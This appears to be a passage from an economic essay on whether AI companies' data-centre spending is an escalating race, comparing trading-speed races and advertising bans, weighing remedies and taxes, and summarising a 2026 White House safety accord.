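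The cloud companies also finance some of this demand. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a cycle in which a cloud company buys shares in an AI developer, which then spends the money on computing power from that company. A large backlog therefore does not only reflect demand from outside customers.

Lenders and investors can also raise every company's budget at once. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, predicts that companies will rely less on their own cash and more on debt, with private lenders playing a fast-growing role. Van Nieuwerburgh describes a similar shift towards leases, joint ventures and loans for individual projects. If lenders became more enthusiastic about AI in general, all the companies could build more even if none of them was responding to its rivals' spending.

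The companies' finances explain how they can afford the spending better than why they want to spend. The four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left over after capital spending) in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter, yet none of them lowered its spending forecast for 2026. Microsoft, whose free cash flow was still positive, lowered its forecast.

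Shortages can both raise and limit a company's spending. Higher prices for memory and storage raised Microsoft's spending, so part of the increase in its budget bought no extra computing power. Rivals' orders may have helped push those prices up. But a company can't buy capacity that nobody can deliver. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to the expansion of AI as better models and chips.

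### What happened when plans changed

The companies' spending forecasts offer a way to look for responses. Fitzgerald collected their forecasts for 2026 at three dates.

| Company | January, $ billion | July, $ billion | October, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

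Between January and July, Amazon raised its spending forecast by 10 percent, Google raised the midpoint of its forecast by 11 percent, and Meta raised its midpoint by 10 percent. The increases could be similar because the companies are matching each other's spending or because they are responding to the same news about demand or chip prices.

Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October is a more promising test because it had a specific cause: outside suppliers delivered capacity late. If the companies' budgets were strategic complements, the others would have had a reason to cut their forecasts too, and if they were substitutes, a reason to raise them. Amazon and Google left their forecasts unchanged, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion.

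But all four companies reported at about the same time, so the others had little or no chance to learn of Microsoft's cut before completing their own forecasts. Any response would come in later announcements and be hard to detect. If each rival cut 17 cents for every dollar that Microsoft cut, it would lower its forecast by $0.85 billion, and Google's and Meta's forecasts are both ranges $10 billion wide. The delay may also have affected rivals, since a shortage that slowed Microsoft's suppliers could have slowed theirs. And because delayed capacity still arrives, rivals had little reason to expect Microsoft to have permanently less capacity.

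The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 was a bigger surprise. R1 came close to the best American models, and DeepSeek had reported low training costs. The five American companies nevertheless increased their capital expenditure that year. They may have wanted to stay ahead of a stronger rival, expected cheaper AI to attract more customers, or been carrying out existing plans. R1 showed a rival's progress, not an increase in its budget, and a company can respond to the two in opposite ways. R1 also revealed cheaper methods to every developer at once, so even a clear change in American budgets would not have shown that one company's spending drives another's.

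### The missing measurement

No study has isolated how much one company building AI data centres changes its spending because another does. Rungcharoenkitkul's *The AI investment race* models the boom as a contest in which firms commit too much money, and calibrates the model to company accounts and deals. The calibration shows what such a contest would imply, but does not measure how companies respond to one another.

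The size of the increase in spending also cannot show whether it is a spiral. Suppose good news that reaches all five companies equally raises their combined spending from $400 billion to $800 billion. The table divides the increase into their direct reaction to the news and their reaction to one another, for different slopes of the response to rivals' average spending.

| Slope of the response | Direct reaction to the news, $ billion | Reaction to rivals, $ billion |
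|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 600 | −200 |
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 333 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 |

The total is the same in every row. In the top row, rivalry reduces spending by $200 billion, and in the bottom row it accounts for half of the increase.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would need events that change one company's spending without affecting its rivals' customers, suppliers or lenders. For example, a local grid operator might refuse to connect one company's data centre, or a fault might delay a chip that only one company uses. Researchers would also need to know when each company approved its projects, how many chips and how much power it ordered, and what demand it expected at the time. The quantities ordered would distinguish real expansion from higher prices, and the approval dates would show whether a company decided before its rival's plans changed. Records of each customer's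 orders would show whether two cloud companies were building for the same laboratory.

Several such events might be enough to detect a strong response. Suppose each one changes a company's spending by $10 billion, and each rival's plans also vary by about $10 billion for unrelated reasons. If the true slope were 0.5, researchers would need about 16 observations of a rival's reaction to distinguish it from zero at the usual level of confidence. Six events with three rivals each would be enough. If the slope were 0.17, they would need about 140 observations, or 46 events.

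## When matching is wasteful, and what slows it

Whether AI companies spend too much depends on whether a rival's extra dollar lowers or raises a firm's profit. The slope of the best response determines whether increases in spending lead to further increases, so even a precise estimate of how the companies respond to one another's budgets would not show whether they overspend.

In equilibrium each firm's marginal return is zero, so a small cut in its budget costs it almost nothing. If its spending harms its rival, the rival gains from the cut. Two firms whose spending harms each other would therefore both do better if both cut back a little, and two firms whose spending helps each other would both do better if both spent more. In the worked example with s = 0 and d = 4, if both firms cut spending from 5 to 4, each loses 1 from its own cut and gains 4 from its rival's.

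The table below gives an example of each combination, using d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of cost-cutting research and Doraszelski's patent race. Each figure is a firm's research as a multiple of the amount that would maximise the two firms' joint profit.

| | Strategic complements | Strategic substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's spending harms the firm | Patent race in which the winner takes all: 2.0 | Cost-cutting research that stays secret: 2.3 |
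| Rival's spending helps the firm | Cost-cutting research that fully reaches the rival: 0.4 | Patent race with free imitation: 0.6 |

Firms do too much research in the top row and too little in the bottom row, regardless of column. The largest excess occurs where budgets are substitutes and no spiral is possible. In the bottom-left cell, both firms would welcome a spiral, because each does less than half the research that would be best for the two together.

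### What customers gain

Joint profit leaves out customers, who may gain more from a race than the firms lose. In the numerical version of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model without spillovers, competing in research leaves the two firms 72 worse off in total than if neither did any research. But it lowers the price from 78 to 66 and raises output from 42 to 54, which is worth 576 to customers.

An agreement between the firms would undo part of that gain. If they planned their research jointly, they would earn 182 more than when they compete, but customers would lose 342. Bloom and colleagues found that research returns far more to society than to the firm that pays for it, which is another reason to be cautious about limiting research in general.

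A race is more likely to be wasteful for everyone if the spending mainly decides who gets a prize that would exist anyway.

### The race for trading speed

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell securities within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose the price of a US stock-index future jumps in Chicago. For a moment, some offers to sell related shares elsewhere are too cheap, and traders race to buy them before the sellers can cancel. Exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so one trader wins even if all of them saw the jump at the same moment and have identical equipment.

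Cramton, Budish and Shim trace the race to this rule in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. An early draft of the paper describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma whose cost ultimately falls on investors. Firms that post offers expect rivals to trade on some of those offers after they are out of date, so they charge everyone slightly more to trade. The traders pay for microwave links, specialised hardware and space next to the exchanges. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a privately built $300 million project from 2010.

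A prisoner's dilemma need not involve complements, but in a 2015 model by Biais, Foucault and Moinas, fast traders make speed more valuable to others. Fast traders act on news before slow ones can, so a slow trader does worse as more traders become fast. Suppose a fast trader earns 10 and a slow one 6 when few traders are fast, but 8 and 1 when most are. The gain from being fast rises from 4 to 7, even though everyone earns less. If the slow trader's earnings had fallen only to 5, the gain would have fallen to 3, and the investments would be substitutes. Complementarity therefore requires fast traders to harm slow traders more than they harm one another.

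Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how much is at stake in races between traders. Most market data show only the orders that changed the market, so they omit the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They counted an event as a race when several traders acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time and some of them failed.

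Traders raced over a typical large company's shares 537 times a day, about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in those shares. An average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes add up to about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). They also estimate that, by their measure, trading would cost investors 17 percent less if exchanges eliminated the races.

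The $5 billion is the value of the prizes, not what traders spend on speed. In an all-pay auction, equal bidders together spend the full value of the prize on average, but stronger bidders keep part of it. Six firms won 82 percent of the London races, so they may well keep some of the value. The worldwide figure is also an extrapolation from nine weeks on one exchange, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. The data do not show how a trader's investment in speed responds to a rival's, so they are better evidence of the race's harm than of its tendency to escalate.

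Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executing them together at a single price. Arriving first within that interval would bring no advantage, so traders who had all seen the same news would compete on price instead of speed, as Chicago Booth explains.

A lead of 10 millionths of a second would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction closed. With auctions every tenth of a second, that would happen one time in 10,000. A trader with a lead of a twentieth of a second would still have an advantage half the time, so the auctions remove the reward for tiny leads but not for large ones. They also don't require anyone to check what traders spend. The main obstacle may be political, since Aquilina and colleagues note that the firms profiting from the races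 have a strong incentive to preserve the present system.

### A limit with a way around it

The US ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio, which took effect in January 1971, is a well-known example of a limit that might benefit the companies it binds. If advertisements mainly move smokers from one brand to another, all the companies could save money by stopping together. The industry's advertising spending fell sharply at first, but within about five years it exceeded its pre-ban level as companies turned to other forms of advertising.

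Tullock's contest suggests that a ban on the most effective advertising medium would save firms nothing once they had learned to use the others. Two firms competing for a prize of 100 each spend 25 whether a dollar of advertising reaches ten people or two, because only the ratio of their efforts matters. The ban would save money if outspending a rival gave less of an advantage in the remaining media. In the general version of the contest, each firm spends r·V/4, where V is the prize and r measures how strongly relative spending affects the chance of winning. Lowering r from 1 to 0.5 would halve each firm's spending to 12.5.

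Economists disagree about how the ban affected profits, and even a clear rise might not have come from savings on advertising. Broadcasters had been required to carry anti-smoking messages alongside cigarette advertisements, and most of those messages disappeared too. The ban may also have protected established brands by making it harder to launch new ones.

### How the remedies compare

A spending limit on all firms reduces the harm they do to one another, whether their budgets are complements or substitutes. The limit has to cover the other ways of competing, and somebody has to enforce it. In the worked example with s = 0 and d = 4, two firms that keep to a limit of 3 earn 9 each. If one secretly spends 5, it earns 13 and the other earns 1.

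If a firm restrains its spending alone, it slows a rival only if the rival's budget is a complement to its own, so that the rival spends less when the firm does. Even then, the response may be small. If the budgets are substitutes, the rival spends more and offsets part of the reduction.

Narrowing the gap between the rewards for winning and losing weakens the motive to race, so firms slow down even if their spending isn't capped. Batch auctions narrow the gap for traders, and licensing or imitation can narrow it for inventors. Narrowing it by the right amount is difficult, because inventors do too little research when others can imitate them freely.

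Joint research can prevent any firm from gaining a lead if discoveries reach every firm at once. It can also save firms from repeating one another's work.

Gan's model of three AI laboratories allows a comparison of versions of all four remedies. Its inputs are mostly assumptions, so the ranking of the remedies is more informative than the exact figures.

| Change | Share of computing power used for research | Length of takeoff period, months | Chance of catastrophe |
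|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One laboratory almost stops its research | 35% at its two rivals | | 57% |
| A head start counts half as much towards winning the prize | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Best common limit that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Best common limit with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Every laboratory publishes its findings at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

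Halving the importance of a head start slows the race almost as much as a common limit with a one-year deadline. In the model, a head start matters less if customers can easily switch to a later product. A policy that made switching easier might therefore slow the race, but Gan does not calculate the effect of such a policy.

Publishing all findings works as well as the common limit because no laboratory can get ahead, and each one's research adds to a single shared danger that it must take into account in full. In practice, publication would achieve less because laboratories would release findings late and keep some secret, and the published ones would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

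A limit agreed between competitors can also break competition law. Gan notes that American authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting case by case instead of banning them, and suggests treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But an agreement that doesn't restrict prices or output can still hurt customers. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the agreement that costs customers 342 covers only research, and the firms still compete fully on output.

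### Taxes and subsidies

Complementarity magnifies the effect of a tax on investment. Suppose a government charges 10 cents for each dollar that a firm spends in the worked example, where budgets are in billions. A taxed firm would cut its budget by $50 million if its rival's stayed the same. The table shows the changes in budgets, in millions of dollars, once both firms have responded.

| s | Tax on both: each firm | Tax on one: that firm | Tax on one: its rival |
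|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complements) | −100 | −67 | −33 |
| 0 (neither) | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| −1 (substitutes) | −33 | −67 | +33 |

A subsidy of the same size has the opposite effects. If budgets are complements, subsidizing both firms raises spending by twice the direct response. This is beneficial if the firms were spending too little, but it adds to the waste if they were spending too much.

The last column matters to a government that can tax only the firms in its own country. Its tax also slows foreign rivals if investments are complements, but if they are substitutes, rivals replace half of the spending that the tax removes. The slopes in this example are much steeper than most estimates. With a slope of 0.17, a tax on both firms would have an effect only 20 percent larger than if each firm ignored the other.

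### When a dominant firm says that exclusion helps it innovate

In an antitrust case, a dominant firm that shuts out a rival may argue that its conduct helps innovation because it does more research when it can keep more of the reward. Whether the argument holds depends on which kind of competition the firm is suppressing and on whether research by one firm leads the other to do more or less.

Suppose a dominant firm and a rival are both trying to develop a new product. The dominant firm earns 10 if neither succeeds, 18 if only it succeeds, 12 if both succeed and 2 if only the rival succeeds. Its own success is therefore worth 8 if the rival fails and 10 if the rival succeeds. When the rival spends more and becomes more likely to succeed, the dominant firm has more reason to do research. It treats the rival's research as a strategic complement. If the dominant firm earned 6 instead of 2 when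 only the rival succeeded, its own success would be worth only 6 if the rival succeeded, and it would treat the rival's research as a substitute.

The dominant firm might exclude its rival by making the rival's research more expensive, for example by raising the price of a patent licence. If a court stops this, the rival does more research. If the dominant firm treats that research as a complement to its own, it does more too, so innovation becomes more likely and the firm's defence fails. If it treats the rival's research as a substitute, it cuts back, and the overall effect depends on the sizes of the two changes.

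The dominant firm might instead shut its rival out of the market for existing products, as Microsoft did to Netscape's browser to protect its operating system. If a court stops this and the dominant firm's profit when neither firm innovates falls from 10 to 7, its gain from innovating alone rises from 8 to 11. Exclusion had reduced its incentive to innovate, so its claim that exclusion encouraged its research is weak. The rival, however, now earns more from its existing product and has less reason to replace it.

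The claim is more plausible if the dominant firm restricts competition between *new* products. If a court order lowers the firm's profit from 12 to 11 when both it and its rival succeed, success is worth less to it. But the order also gives the rival more reason to innovate. If the dominant firm treats the rival's research as a complement and responds strongly to it, the rival's extra research can outweigh the lost incentive.

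This reasoning concerns only innovation. Exclusion can also raise prices, which may leave customers worse off even if products improve faster, as in some of Goettler and Gordon's simulations of the processor market.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of safeguards for companies that train and release the most advanced models:

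- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and oversees the repairs

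Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models do not break into computer systems, and they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

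The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI or how much they invest. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, three of the five companies behind most of the spending on data centres, did not sign it. Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre for internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race.

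Some restraint is happening outside the accord. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that his company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The day before, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Restraint by one firm slows the industry only to the extent that its rivals also hold back.

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much by arriving early. Its audits could still make development safer if they led companies to do more safety research. Gan calculates that if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories would also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, because the extra safety work makes speed less dangerous. With the same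 safety effort and a common limit on research, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. Even if the accord's safeguards became law, a possibility it leaves open, each company could still choose its own speed.
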